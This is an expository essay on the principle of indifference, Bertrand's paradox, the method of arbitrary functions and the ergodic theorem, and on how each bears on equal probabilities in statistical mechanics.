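The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), gave the principle of indifference its name and took many of his criticisms of it from von Kries. In one of his examples, we have no evidence about the colour of a book. The book is either red or not red, so the principle gives red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue, although the book can be at most one of these colours.

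Keynes's remedy was to apply the principle only to indivisible alternatives. An alternative is divisible if, as far as we know, it splits into further alternatives of the same kind as its rivals. "Not red" splits into black, blue, green and so on, so it should not get the same probability as red. The rule also rules out treating d'Alembert's three cases as equally likely, because a first throw of heads splits into heads-heads and heads-tails. In the toy gas of 100 molecules, it supports giving equal probabilities to arrangements rather than counts, since almost every count splits into many arrangements.

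Those arrangements are indivisible only because the toy description is so crude. The left half of the box can itself be halved, and a continuous quantity has no smallest interval. Keynes proposed counting intervals of some definite length, as short as one likes. This does not help with the gram of substance. Of a thousand equal intervals of volume, 500 lie below 2 cubic centimetres, but of a thousand equal intervals of density, 750 correspond to volumes below 2. The proportions are the same with a million intervals.

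### A chord, a glass of wine and a cube

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the most famous example in 1889. A chord is a straight line joining two points on a circle. Bertrand asked for the probability that a chord drawn at random is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the same circle, and he gave three answers. The chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre.

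Under an endpoint rule, one end of the chord is fixed and the other is equally likely to fall anywhere on the rim. If we put a corner of the triangle at the fixed end, the chord is longer than the triangle's side when its free end falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the rim, so the probability is 1/3.

Under a distance rule, the chord's direction is fixed and its distance from the centre is equally likely to have any value from zero to the radius. Half of these distances are short enough, so the probability is 1/2.

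Under a midpoint rule, the chord's midpoint is equally likely to fall anywhere inside the circle. The chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle only if its midpoint falls inside a smaller concentric circle with half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

The circle is symmetric, so it does not matter which of the chord's endpoints or directions we fix. Bertrand held that the answers were neither false nor correct, because the question was badly posed.

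The trouble with chords also arises for a mixture of wine and water, where no geometry is involved. Richard von Mises, a mathematician who defined probability as long-run frequency, used this example against the principle. In his original wording, as quoted in *Probabilities as Measures of Information*, the ratio of water to wine lay between 1 and 2. In a common variant, the ratio of wine to water lies between 1/3 and 3, and the problem is to find the probability that there is at most twice as much wine as water.

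If the ratio of wine to water is equally likely to have any value in its range, the probability that there is at most twice as much wine as water is (2 − 1/3) ÷ (3 − 1/3), or 5/8. The ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/3 and 3, and the same condition means that it is at least 1/2, so spreading probability evenly over this ratio gives (3 − 1/2) ÷ (3 − 1/3), or 15/16. The share of wine in the whole glass lies between 1/4 and 3/4, and the condition means that it is at most 2/3, so spreading probability evenly over the share gives 5/6.

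The simplest example comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's chapter *Indifference*. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres, and we want the probability that a cube has an edge of at most 1 centimetre. If we treat all edge lengths as equally likely, the probability is 1/2. If we treat all face areas as equally likely, it is 1/4, because the areas go up to 4 square centimetres and a cube with a 1-centimetre edge has faces of 1 square centimetre. Volumes go up to 8 cubic centimetres, so treating them the same way gives 1/8. Keynes's restriction does not help, because lengths, areas and volumes are all infinitely divisible.

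### Jaynes tosses straws

The American physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that Bertrand's question had one right answer, and that it mattered to physics as well. A physicist who knows only the volume, energy and number of molecules of a gas seems to have just as little basis for a probability distribution over its microstates, yet Maxwell had correctly predicted the viscosity of gases. In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) proposed applying indifference to problems rather than to events. If two problems put a person in the same state of knowledge, that person must assign the same probabilities in both.

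Jaynes imagined someone tossing long straws onto a floor with a circle drawn on it. Bertrand did not specify which way the observer faces, how large the circle is or where it lies. Jaynes argued that if the question has a definite answer, that answer must stay the same if we rotate, resize or move the circle. All of Bertrand's rules meet the rotation requirement, but the other requirements exclude two of them, as the following figures show.

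| Even spread over | Longer than the side, original circle | Longer than the side, concentric circle half the size | Passing within a tenth of a radius of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints on the rim | 0.333 | 0.483 | 0.064 |
| Distance from the centre | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Midpoint over the area | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.010 |

Every straw that crosses the smaller circle also crosses the larger one, so the same straws can be used to answer Bertrand's question for both. If they follow the endpoint rule on the larger circle, 48% of the chords they make on the smaller one are longer than the side of its triangle, but the rule requires 33%. The endpoint rule can therefore hold for only one size of circle.

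More generally, let F(r) be the probability that a straw crossing a circle of radius R passes within a distance r of its centre. Shrinking everything by a factor a must leave the proportions unchanged, so F(ar)/F(aR) = F(r). The only solutions are F(r) = (r/R)^q, where q is a positive number. The probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^q. The distance rule has q = 1 and the midpoint rule has q = 2, so the scaling requirement rules out neither.

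Shifting the circle can settle the choice. Under the midpoint rule, the straws are sparse around the centre, with only 1% passing within a tenth of a radius of it. If the circle had been drawn slightly to one side, the same straws could not be sparse in the same way around both the old centre and the new one. Only q = 1 avoids this conflict, which leaves the distance rule and the answer 1/2. Henri Poincaré had already found the distribution of lines that stays the same under rotations and shifts, and Jaynes added a reason for requiring it.

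He also gave a reason to expect it in practice. He accepted that having no reason to prefer one event to another does not make them happen equally often, and that a precise enough machine could produce any distribution of chords. But if the straws depart from the distance rule, they must produce different distributions on different circles. A person who cannot be sure of hitting a given circle is unlikely to have the skill to produce those differences consistently.

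Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a circle 5 inches across. They sorted the chords from 128 successful tosses into ten classes of length, and the results fitted the prediction with a measure of error that Jaynes called "embarrassingly low". The sample was large enough to distinguish the three rules, since the distance rule predicts about 64 chords longer than the side, give or take 6, while the endpoint rule predicts 43 and the midpoint rule 32.

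The same approach works for an older problem, in which someone drops a needle on a floor with parallel lines two needle-lengths apart. If all angles of the needle are equally likely, it crosses a line with probability 1/π, or about 0.318. If instead all values of its extent perpendicular to the lines are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. Van Fraassen shows that only a uniform distribution over angles stays uniform when the floor is rotated, and experiments agree with 1/π.

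### Where the symmetries come from

Jaynes's straws lie on the floor independently of the circle, so moving the circle leaves them in place. Chords can also be made from the circle itself, by spinning a pointer at its centre twice and joining the two points on the rim. These chords move and scale with the circle, and the probability stays at 1/3. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, varies how the chords are selected and derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same symmetries that Jaynes used.

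Bertrand did not mention straws, and nothing in his question requires the chords to exist independently of the circle. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) takes indifference to require only that rotation makes no difference, and proves that any answer from 0 to 1 is then acceptable. Jaynes derived a definite answer by assuming that the question has one, and he defended this assumption as a courtesy to whoever asked it. That defence gives little reason to expect his answer to predict where straws will fall. The experiment confirms only that people toss straws in the way his symmetries describe. Van Fraassen makes a similar point: when such a prediction succeeds, it is because nature happens to fit the model we started from.

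The method only partly resolves the other examples. When only the unit of measurement is arbitrary, it spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of the quantity. This removes the conflict between volume and density, because taking the reciprocal only reverses the sign of the logarithm. It also works for cubes with edges between 1 and 3 centimetres. The probability that an edge is at most 2 centimetres is log 2/log 3, or about 0.63, whether it is calculated from edge length or face area. But van Fraassen's factory makes cubes of any size down to zero, so the logarithm extends to minus infinity, and no probability distribution can be even over an infinite range.

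Spreading probability evenly over the logarithm also fails for the wine and water problem, even though none of the quantities can be zero. Van Fraassen credits the philosopher Peter Milne with showing why. In the glass described above, an even spread over the logarithm of the ratio gives a probability of 0.815 that there is at most twice as much wine as water, whichever liquid comes first in the ratio. An even spread over the logarithm of the wine's share of the glass gives 0.893, and one over the logarithm of the water's share gives 0.738. Jaynes conceded that he could not solve this problem, and suggested that it leaves so much open that no distribution could satisfy all the symmetries at once.

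Maximum entropy, Jaynes's rule of choosing the most spread-out distribution that fits what is known, does not help either. When only the range is known, that distribution is uniform, but we still have to choose the quantity over which it is uniform. The rule gives 5/8, 15/16 or 5/6, depending on the choice. *Probabilities as Measures of Information* works with the shares of the two liquids in the mixture but does not claim to have solved von Mises's problem. It compares the problem to a physics paper that a referee would send back because it does not state what the experimenter measured.

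### One question or several?

If the chord problem has no single answer, a defender of indifference can say that Bertrand asked several questions at once. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Nicholas Shackel (2007) argues that both this reply and Jaynes's attempt to find a single well-posed question fail. He concludes that the paradox still refutes the principle. In his 2024 book of the same title, he is more conciliatory and uses a more general principle about evidence to restrict the cases to which indifference applies.

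In *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox* (2024), Shackel does reject one of Bertrand's answers, the one given by the midpoint rule. He objects that every diameter has the same midpoint, so the rule gives infinitely many long chords a total probability of zero. As stated, this objection also applies to the endpoint and distance rules, which give diameters a total probability of zero too, yet he thinks both can be made mathematically rigorous.

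According to *A study of mathematical determination through Bertrand's paradox*, Darrell Rowbottom argued in 2013 that each of Bertrand's rules draws from only some of the chords, since it fixes an endpoint or a direction in advance. Dominic Klyve replied that choosing a radius at random and then a chord perpendicular to it makes every chord available. Klyve's reply seems right, but it does not determine how often each chord should be chosen.

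Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, attribute the problem to the hidden assumption that relabelling the cases one for one turns the uniform distribution over the old labels into the uniform distribution over the new ones. They prove that this is not true in general. The cubes show why. Each edge length corresponds to exactly one volume, but if the lengths are uniformly distributed, the volumes are concentrated towards zero.

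Relabelling does not change any probability. If the chance of an edge of at most 1 centimetre is 1/2, then so is the chance of a volume of at most 1 cubic centimetre, because these are the same cubes. The answer drops to 1/8 only if we spread probability evenly over volumes instead of edge lengths. For this reason, Gyenis and Rédei deny that the paradox refutes the principle of indifference. They also argue that no version of the principle could guarantee successful predictions. Their defence keeps the principle consistent, but someone betting on the cubes still does not know which uniform distribution to use.

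Caputo and Buonocore (2025), in *On Bertrand's Paradox and a Bridge Between the Principle of Indifference and Frequentist Probability*, answer that we should first describe the device that produces the chords. A straw pinned to the rim and spun gives the endpoint rule, and a straw that slides across the circle without turning gives the distance rule. Each device has its own set of outcomes and its own probabilities, so the answers do not conflict. Van Fraassen had anticipated this kind of reply and objected that the principle was supposed to supply missing information, and it cannot do that if someone has to tell us which quantity is evenly spread.

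Even a description of how the device is built may not be enough to determine the probability, because we also need to know how it moves. For the midpoint rule, Caputo and Buonocore propose an arm that rotates about the centre while a straw slides along it. If the straw is equally likely to stop anywhere along the arm, half of the chords have midpoints within half a radius of the centre, and the probability is 1/2. For the probability to be 1/4, the straw has to stop more often towards the rim, in proportion to the distance from the centre.

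### What singles out one description

Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, proves that ignorance alone cannot provide the missing measure of size. If a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 stays the same when we cut the interval into equal pieces and rearrange them, equal pieces must have equal probabilities, so the distribution is uniform. If we then squeeze the lower half of the interval into the lowest quarter and stretch the upper half over the rest, the lowest quarter has a probability of 1/2, while a uniform distribution gives it 1/4. No distribution stays the same under both the rearranging and the stretching, so we have to know beforehand which pieces count as equal.

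Spreading belief over the possible distributions does not avoid this problem. Shackel objected that there are many ways to average over distributions and no neutral way to choose among them. Sassoli de Bianchi replies that the choice does not matter once we have a measure of size, because any average that treats stretches of equal length alike comes out uniform. But he accepts Shackel's point that different measures lead to different answers.

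The measure has to come from the way the quantity arises. Someone who tosses straws carelessly onto a floor does not aim at any particular place or direction, so the measure should stay the same under shifts and rotations. Only one measure on the lines of a plane does so, apart from its overall scale, and it gives a probability of 1/2. If two pebbles land independently on the rim, with no part of it favoured, and mark the ends of a chord, the probability is 1/3. If a single pebble marks the midpoint of the chord and is equally likely to land in any two equal areas of the disc, the probability is 1/4.

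The other examples become solvable in the same way. If the factory sets its cutting machine to every length equally often, the probability of a small cube is 1/2. If it pours molten iron into moulds of every volume equally often, the probability is 1/8. If a waiter fills between a quarter and three-quarters of a glass with wine, with every level equally likely, and tops it up with water, the probability is 5/6. A symmetry can replace such details if the process has that symmetry and exactly one distribution satisfies it. More than one distribution satisfies the rotational symmetry of Bertrand's circle, and there may be none that satisfies the combined symmetries of wine and water.

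For a gas, the laws of motion provide a measure of size, because they preserve phase volume. This meets part of von Kries's demand, but it does not show that a gas starts out evenly spread over its microstates or ever becomes so.

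## When the motion makes the starting probabilities irrelevant (1896–2025)

Roulette is a simpler case of the problem of how a gas could become evenly spread over its microstates. Croupiers don't spin the wheel at every speed equally often, yet red and black come up about equally often. Poincaré showed that almost any distribution of starting speeds gives the two colors nearly equal chances. Mathematicians call his technique the method of arbitrary functions, because the function describing the starting probabilities can take almost any form.

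The historical study *Poincaré's Odds* (2012) quotes Poincaré asking in 1899 how we can know that two cases are equally probable. Von Kries had suggested part of the answer in 1886. According to *On error operators related to the arbitrary functions principle* (2013), he argued, without proof, that if the sectors of a roulette wheel were infinitely small, neighbouring sectors would have equal probabilities, and so would the two colours.

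### Poincaré's wheel

In his textbook *Calcul des probabilités*, first published in 1896, Poincaré (1912) considered a wheel with many equal sectors, alternately red and black. Someone spins it, and a fixed pointer shows the colour at which it stops. Let θ be the total angle through which the wheel turns, and let f(θ) be its probability density, so that the area under f between two angles is the probability that θ falls between them. Poincaré treated f as unknown, assuming only that θ stays within a range of length L and that the slope of f is never steeper than M.

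Let each sector have width ε, and pair every red sector with the black one after it. If we move from a point in the red sector to the matching point in the black one, we move by ε, so f changes by at most Mε. The areas above the two sectors therefore differ by at most Mε × ε. The range contains L/2ε pairs (taking this to be a whole number), so

|P(red) − P(black)| ≤ (L/2ε) × Mε² = MLε/2.

Poincaré's own bound was twice as large, because he compared the highest and lowest values of f across both sectors. Both bounds shrink to zero as the sectors become narrower.

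For example, suppose the wheel has 36 sectors, so ε is 1/36 of a turn, and suppose it always makes between 10 and 20 turns. Let f rise in a straight line from zero at 10 turns to a peak at 15, then fall back to zero at 20. The area under this triangle must be 1, so the peak is 0.2 and the slope is 0.04. The bound is 0.04 × 10 × 1/36 ÷ 2, or 0.0056, and the probability of red lies between 0.497 and 0.503. The true value is even closer to 1/2, because the rising side of the triangle makes one colour more likely and the falling side makes the other more likely.

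The choice of which quantity to spread probability over, which caused the difficulty with Bertrand's chords and van Fraassen's cubes, also hardly matters here. If friction slows the wheel at a constant rate, the total rotation is proportional to the square of the starting speed. Spreading probability evenly over rotations from 10 to 20 turns gives a probability of 0.500 to a rotation of at most 15 turns, while spreading it evenly over the corresponding starting speeds gives 0.543. Yet the resulting probabilities for red differ by less than 0.0005.

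### How the result can fail

The bound is useful only when it is small. Suppose one half of a wheel is red and the other black, and a gentle push rotates it by between 0 and 1 turn, most often by about half a turn. If f is again a triangle and the red half covers rotations from a quarter to three-quarters of a turn, the probability of red is 3/4. With 36 sectors and the same push, the bound guarantees that the probability of red is between 0.47 and 0.53.

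Narrow sectors do not help if the spin is too precise. Suppose a machine always turns the 36-sector wheel through 15 turns, to within 5 degrees. Each sector is 10 degrees wide, so if 15 turns bring the centre of a red sector to the pointer, red comes up every time.

The density can also be too uneven. For example, the density f(θ) = (1 + sin 36πθ)/10, with θ measured in turns, covers the whole range from 10 to 20 turns but is higher over each red sector and lower over each black one, so the probability of red is 0.82. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, points out that for any number of sectors, some density makes red as close to certain as one likes. However, a croupier would have to control the wheel to within a few degrees over more than ten turns to produce such a density.

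### Faster spins and longer waits

The limit of ever narrower sectors does not describe real wheels, which have a fixed number of sectors. In 1934 the mathematician Eberhard Hopf kept the number of sectors fixed and considered faster and faster spins. Suppose a starting speed of 1 turn per second carries our 36-sector wheel through 5 turns. Near that speed, each band of speeds that ends in a single sector is about 0.0028 turns per second wide. Near 2 turns per second, the bands are half as wide, so the density generally varies less from one band to the next. As the spins get faster without limit, the final positions approach an even spread for every distribution of starting speeds that has a density.

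Waiting longer has a similar effect. Poincaré considered many small planets on nearly circular orbits. If a planet starts at longitude b and moves at a steady rate a, its longitude after time t is b + at. If the planets' rates differ by up to 0.04 degrees a day, the fastest gets about four full turns ahead of the slowest in a century. The planets end up spread almost evenly around the sky, even if they started close together.

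But each planet keeps its own speed, so the motion evens out their positions without changing the distribution of their speeds. To justify the equal-probability postulate this way, we would need motion that mixes the molecules' momenta as well as their positions.

### Strevens and the speeds people use

Strevens (2011), in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, builds on Hopf's analysis but doubts that the limit explains anything about real wheels. People cannot spin a wheel beyond a certain speed, and he thinks the wheel's behaviour above that speed is irrelevant to its behaviour at the speeds they use. Butterfield replies that such analyses can also show how quickly the probabilities approach equality, so we can check whether ordinary speeds are fast enough. Poincaré's bound allows a similar check without taking a limit.

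Strevens calls a mechanism microconstant if, within any small range of starting conditions, about the same share leads to a given outcome. He calls this share the strike ratio. For red, it is 1/2 on the ordinary wheel and 1/3 on a wheel with a third of its sectors red. The method therefore gives equal probabilities only when the mechanism divides the starting conditions equally among the outcomes.

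He also avoids assuming a probability for each starting speed by using how often people actually spin wheels at each speed. If neighbouring speeds occur about equally often in nearly all long series of spins, he defines the probability of red as the strike ratio. These frequencies are facts about what people do, so nobody has to divide their belief among the possibilities.

The same reasoning works for several spins together. Suppose a croupier's second spin tends to be about as fast as the first. If the distribution of pairs of speeds is smooth enough, each of the four sequences of two results, such as two reds, still has a probability of about 1/4, even though the speeds are not independent. This differs from Laplace's coin with an unknown bias, for which the four sequences are not equally probable.

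### Myrvold's reasonable credences

Another approach treats the starting probabilities as degrees of belief. In *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry*, a review of a book by the philosopher Wayne Myrvold, Robertson and Franklin (2024) describe two people watching a roulette wheel. Alice thinks the croupier is equally likely to use any speed within a certain range, while Bob expects speeds close to one value. Both still give nearly the same probability to red.

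Myrvold (2010), in *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances*, developed this idea from a suggestion by the statistician Leonard Savage. Myrvold (2014), in *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics*, says that a claim about a later time has an "epistemic chance" of λ if every reasonable credence about the system's earlier state, combined with the laws of motion, gives the claim a probability within a small tolerance of λ.

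Some motions produce an uneven spread. In one of Myrvold's examples, a ball moves in steps along a line from 0 to 1, and each step takes it from position x to 4x(1 − x). If all starting positions are equally likely, the ball initially has a probability of 0.500 of being in the middle half of the line. After one, two and three steps, the probability is 0.366, 0.341 and 0.335, and it approaches 1/3. The ball is more likely to be near the ends, so applying the principle of indifference to its position would give the wrong answer. Robertson and Franklin report that several different starting distributions come close to the same final distribution after only five steps.

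Myrvold thinks something similar happens in a gas. Suppose someone removes a partition that has confined a gas to the left half of a box. After the gas has settled, no feasible measurement could reveal where it started. The microcanonical distribution then predicts later measurements practically as well as a full calculation from the starting credences would, so physicists can use it instead.

The uniform distribution is only a substitute, because it also implies that the gas was almost certainly already evenly spread an hour ago, which we may know is false. Nobody can do the full calculation for a real gas. Myrvold argues that the starting conditions of gases plausibly stop affecting them in this way, but he does not prove it, and attempts at a proof have usually relied on ergodicity or related properties.

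### What still has to be assumed

Poincaré admitted that we could calculate nothing if we knew nothing about f. He needed only a limit on its slope, but that is still an assumption about probabilities. Myrvold agrees that the method "does not generate probabilities out of nothing".

De Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, argues that the method cannot make probabilities objective. The method adds up the probabilities of the starting speeds that lead to red, so the result is a degree of belief if those probabilities are degrees of belief, and a frequency if they are frequencies. She also denies that a probability becomes more objective by being insensitive to the starting conditions, since the properties of a chaotic system are objective even though they depend very sensitively on how it started. Finally, if f, the distribution of starting speeds, describes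 only the current spin, it gives the actual speed a probability of 1, and the argument for equal chances fails.

Supporters of the method can accept most of this. A smooth density is a much weaker assumption than a uniform one, and people with very different densities for the speed can still agree on the probability of red. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, accepts that the method needs some starting probabilities and takes them from reasonable initial credences. De Canson accepts that the method shows why the probabilities of the colours depend so little on those of individual speeds, and that its conditions hold for most actual spins. Her objection counts against using the method to define objective probability, but much less against using it to explain why red and black come up equally often, because we can measure the frequencies of starting speeds.

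For Myrvold, it remains open which credences are reasonable. Someone could believe that the croupier's starting speeds tend to produce red rather than the neighbouring black sectors, and the wheel's motion would not even out that person's credences in red and black. The natural reply is that nobody should believe this without evidence of a trick or extraordinary skill. That reply brings back a weak form of the principle of indifference, which requires nearly equal credences only for starting speeds that are very close together.

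### 350,757 coin tosses

Coins are a good test of this reasoning because a model of their motion predicts a small departure from equal probabilities. In 1986 Joseph Keller analysed a coin that starts flat and spins as it rises and falls. A coin that leaves the hand at 2 metres per second returns to the same height after about 0.41 seconds. At 20 turns per second it completes about 8 turns, and spinning it 6% faster adds half a turn, which reverses the result. The result is even more sensitive for faster tosses, so any smooth distribution of speeds brings the probability of heads close to 1/2.

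In 2007 Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery added that people usually make the coin wobble. A wobbling coin spends more of its flight with its starting side facing up, so it is more likely to land that way. From high-speed recordings of 27 tosses, they estimated that a coin lands on its starting side about 51% of the time. Tossing it faster would not by itself remove this bias, because the wobble changes the strike ratio.

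Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, tested the prediction with 48 people and 44 kinds of coin. Five students tossed coins for their thesis project, 35 people took part in "coin flipping marathons" of up to 12 hours, and others joined through the internet. They tossed in sequences of about 100. Each person chose the first starting side at random, caught the coin in the hand, recorded the result and began the next toss with the side that had just landed up. They repeated the toss if they dropped the coin, and they filmed their tosses so that the researchers could check the records.

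In 178,079 of 350,757 tosses (50.8%), the coin landed with the same side up as when it started. That is about 2,700 more than half, whereas chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 300. Heads came up 175,421 times (50.01%). A bias towards the starting side does not favour heads if the coin starts heads-up about as often as tails-up. The coin's symmetry does not make "same side" and "other side" equally probable, though someone who knew nothing about wobble might have given them equal probabilities too.

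The share of same-side results varied between people, from 48.7% to 60.1%. A model that allows for these differences puts the average at 51.0%, with a 95% interval from 50.5% to 51.5%. Leaving out the four people with the highest rates lowers the overall share to 50.6%, still clearly above half. The bias also fell as people tossed more coins, perhaps because practice reduced the wobble, although Bartoš and colleagues could not rule out tiredness or fading attention.

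The participants knew the hypothesis, so some of them could have influenced their results. The researchers consider this unlikely but suggest hiding the purpose in future experiments. They calculate that a person who knew the starting side could win 19 dollars on average from 1,000 one-dollar bets. A casino would make about 27 dollars from the same number of bets on single-zero roulette.

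## The ergodic theorem and the equal-probability postulate (1902–1938)

Boltzmann had derived the equal-probability postulate from the unproved premise that a gas eventually passes through every microstate its energy allows. In 1913 mathematicians proved this premise false. By 1932 others had found a weaker condition that leads to the same conclusion, but philosophers and physicists still disagree about whether it justifies the postulate.

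### Gibbs's ensembles

In 1902 the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs published the book that gave statistical mechanics its name. He studied ensembles, imaginary collections of systems that obey the same laws of motion but are in different microstates. An ensemble has a density in phase space, and the share of its systems in a region is the probability that a randomly picked system will be there. Lavis (2007), in *Boltzmann, Gibbs and the Concept of Equilibrium*, points out that equilibrium in this approach means the density does not change with time. Equilibrium is a property of the ensemble, while each system in it keeps changing its microstate.

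Physicists predict a pressure by calculating its phase average, the average over all the systems in the ensemble. Many ensembles are stationary, because any density that depends only on the energy stays the same as the systems move. But on a single energy surface all these densities are uniform, so for an isolated system of known energy they reduce to the microcanonical distribution.

Gibbs did not try to prove that a real gas must behave like the average of such a collection. According to Uffink, in *Introductory note to 1906*, he wanted a "rational" foundation for the theory and left "the mysteries of nature" alone. He waited until the last chapter to assume that his systems consist of a finite number of molecules. He left open why a stationary ensemble should represent the equilibrium properties of one system. *The Gibbs Paradox*, a history of a related problem, lists this question among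 the basic difficulties of the theory.

### No path passes through every point

The physicist Paul Ehrenfest and the mathematician Tatiana Ehrenfest-Afanassjewa examined the foundations of statistical mechanics in a 1911 encyclopedia article. They took Boltzmann and Maxwell to mean that a single undisturbed motion eventually passes through every point of the energy surface. They also described the weaker quasi-ergodic hypothesis, that the path comes arbitrarily close to every point.

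Two years later Artur Rosenthal and Michel Plancherel independently proved that the stronger version is false. Lebowitz and Penrose (1973) note that the proof applies whenever the energy surface has more than one dimension. A ball bobbing on a spring is an exception. Its phase space is a plane, its microstates of a given energy form a closed curve, and its state travels around the whole curve repeatedly.

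With more dimensions, the path of the microstate misses almost all of the energy surface. In one second, the microstate traces a short smooth curve, which has zero volume on the surface. The whole path consists of one such curve for each second, past and future. We can number these curves 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the volume of the path is at most a sum of zeros, which is zero.

Van Lith (2001), in *Ergodic Theory, Interpretations of Probability and the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, argues from dimension instead. A path that never crosses itself matches the points of a line one for one and without breaks, and such a matching cannot turn one dimension into several. Some continuous curves fill a square, but they pass through some points more than once. A mechanical system that returns to an earlier microstate must repeat its whole motion, so its path is a closed loop.

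These proofs apply only if phase space is continuous, so they do not affect the reading that Gallavotti defends, on which Boltzmann had a finite number of cells in mind. The quasi-ergodic hypothesis was a poor substitute, since nobody could prove it for a realistic gas. Badino adds that proving it would not have been enough, because mathematicians later found systems whose paths come close to every point but whose time averages differ from their phase averages.

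### The theorems of Birkhoff and von Neumann

A pointer that moves around a dial by the same fraction of a turn at every step illustrates what the path has to do. Length along the rim corresponds to phase volume, and each step preserves length.

If the step is 0.4 of a turn, the pointer visits only five positions. It spends 2/5 of its steps in the first quarter of the dial if it starts from 0 (at positions 0 and 0.2), but only 1/5 if it starts from 0.1. If the step is √2 − 1, or about 0.4142 of a turn, the pointer never returns to the same position. If it starts from 0, 26 of its first 100 positions are in the first quarter, and in the long run the share approaches 1/4 wherever it starts.

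The American mathematician George Birkhoff and the Hungarian-born John von Neumann proved general theorems about such long-run averages. As *Ergodic theorem, ergodic theory, and statistical mechanics* recounts, their proofs appeared almost simultaneously in 1931 and 1932. Let f be a quantity that depends on the microstate, such as the force on a wall, and let x(t) be the microstate at time t of a system that starts at x. The time average of f is

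f*(x) = lim (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ f(x(t)) dt as T → ∞.

Birkhoff and von Neumann both assumed that the motion preserves volume, which Liouville's theorem guarantees. Applying their results to a gas also requires the accessible region to have a finite volume. Birkhoff proved that the average of a quantity up to time T approaches a limit as T grows, for every starting microstate outside a set of zero volume. Von Neumann proved that the squared difference between this average and its limit, averaged over all starting microstates, shrinks to zero as T grows.

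The time average can still depend on where the system starts, as it does for the pointer with steps of 0.4. To exclude this, we must also require that the accessible phase space does not split into two invariant parts of positive volume. A part is invariant if every path that starts in it stays in it. Mathematicians call this condition metric transitivity or indecomposability, and it is equivalent to ergodicity in the modern sense. The pointer with steps of 0.4 does not meet it. Suppose we mark five arcs, each a tenth of the dial long, starting at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A pointer in one marked arc always moves to another, so the marked and unmarked halves of the dial are both invariant.

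Under this condition, almost every starting microstate has the same time average f*. Starting a second later changes only a negligible part of an infinitely long record, so f* is constant along each path. If almost all paths did not share one value, some number c would split the microstates into two sets of positive volume, one with f* above c and the other with f* at or below c. Each set would be invariant, contrary to the condition. The common value must be the phase average, because a motion that preserves volume leaves the average of f over all microstates unchanged.

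If f equals 1 inside a region and 0 outside it, the time average is the share of time the system spends in the region, and the phase average is the region's share of the volume. Boltzmann concluded that these two shares are equal, and this conclusion no longer requires the system's path to pass through every point.

### Why one stationary density remains

The same condition also implies that the uniform density is the only stationary one. Let ρ be a stationary density. Because the motion preserves volume, the density moves with the microstates unchanged. Since ρ at each point also does not change with time, it must be constant along each path. If ρ took different values on different paths, some number c would divide the microstates into two invariant sets of positive volume, one with ρ above c and the other with ρ at or below c. The condition rules this out. The density is therefore the same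 almost everywhere, and since the total probability is 1, it equals 1 divided by the accessible volume.

Badino proves that the condition holds exactly when no other conserved quantity divides the energy surface in this way. In a box with a wall down the middle, for example, the number of molecules on the left is such a quantity.

The proof applies only to distributions that have a density. In an ordinary box, for example, the molecules could all bounce straight back and forth between two opposite walls without ever meeting. A distribution that puts all the probability on this motion is also stationary, but it has no density because the path has no volume.

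### Tolman's postulate

The American physicist Richard Tolman nevertheless based his influential textbook, *The Principles of Statistical Mechanics* (1938), on a postulate instead of these theorems. He assumed that equal volumes of phase space are equally probable when they agree equally well with what we know about a system. He thought the postulate reasonable because, by Liouville's theorem, the laws of mechanics do not concentrate systems in any particular region. But he held that it could ultimately be justified only by checking its consequences against experiment.

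In 1938 the ergodic theorem was little help in practice, because nobody had shown that a realistic gas meets its condition. Even for hard balls, one of the simplest models of a gas, there was no general proof until 2010, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ergodic Hierarchy* (2011). Tolman also saw statistical mechanics as a way to make predictions from incomplete knowledge. The laws of mechanics determine how a microstate changes but not which microstate a gas is in now, so the probabilities of microstates require a separate assumption.

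Experiments support the postulate strongly, but they cannot show that the weights are exactly equal, because even large errors in the weights of rare arrangements would go unnoticed. Tolman's approach also does not explain why the postulate works. Some physicists still prefer an assumption about how systems move. *Is entropy objective*, for instance, takes for granted that systems explore their accessible microstates uniformly.

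### How long a measurement lasts

Applying the ergodic theorem to measurements also requires treating a reading as an average over infinite time. A pressure gauge responds slowly compared with molecules, so its reading is supposed to be a time average. *Probability Turns Material* defends treating the time as infinite on the grounds that a measurement may last 10¹² or more microscopic units of time.

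But 10¹² is tiny compared with the number of microstates. At 10¹² changes a second, even the toy gas of 100 molecules would need 40 billion years to go through every arrangement, and in one second it visits fewer than one in 10¹⁸ of them. A slow gauge could still give a steady reading without the system visiting every arrangement, because when there are many particles, nearly all arrangements are close to evenly spread and a small sample is usually enough.

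Birkhoff's theorem also sets no limit on how long the average takes to settle. Suppose the pointer's step is 0.4 of a turn plus √2 billionths of a turn. This pointer is ergodic, but in a million steps it drifts only 0.0014 of a turn from its five original positions. If it starts at 0.1, it spends 1/5 of those million steps in the first quarter of the dial, even though the share eventually approaches 1/4.

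Van Lith raises a more basic objection. The infinite-time average is a property of the whole motion, so if every measurement yielded it, repeated measurements of the same gas would always agree, and nobody could watch a gas spread through a container. Badino makes the same point about Brownian motion, the visible jitter of tiny grains in a liquid, which happens even in equilibrium. Van Lith adds that equilibrium is not a premise of the ergodic argument, although phase averages predict measurements successfully only for systems in equilibrium.

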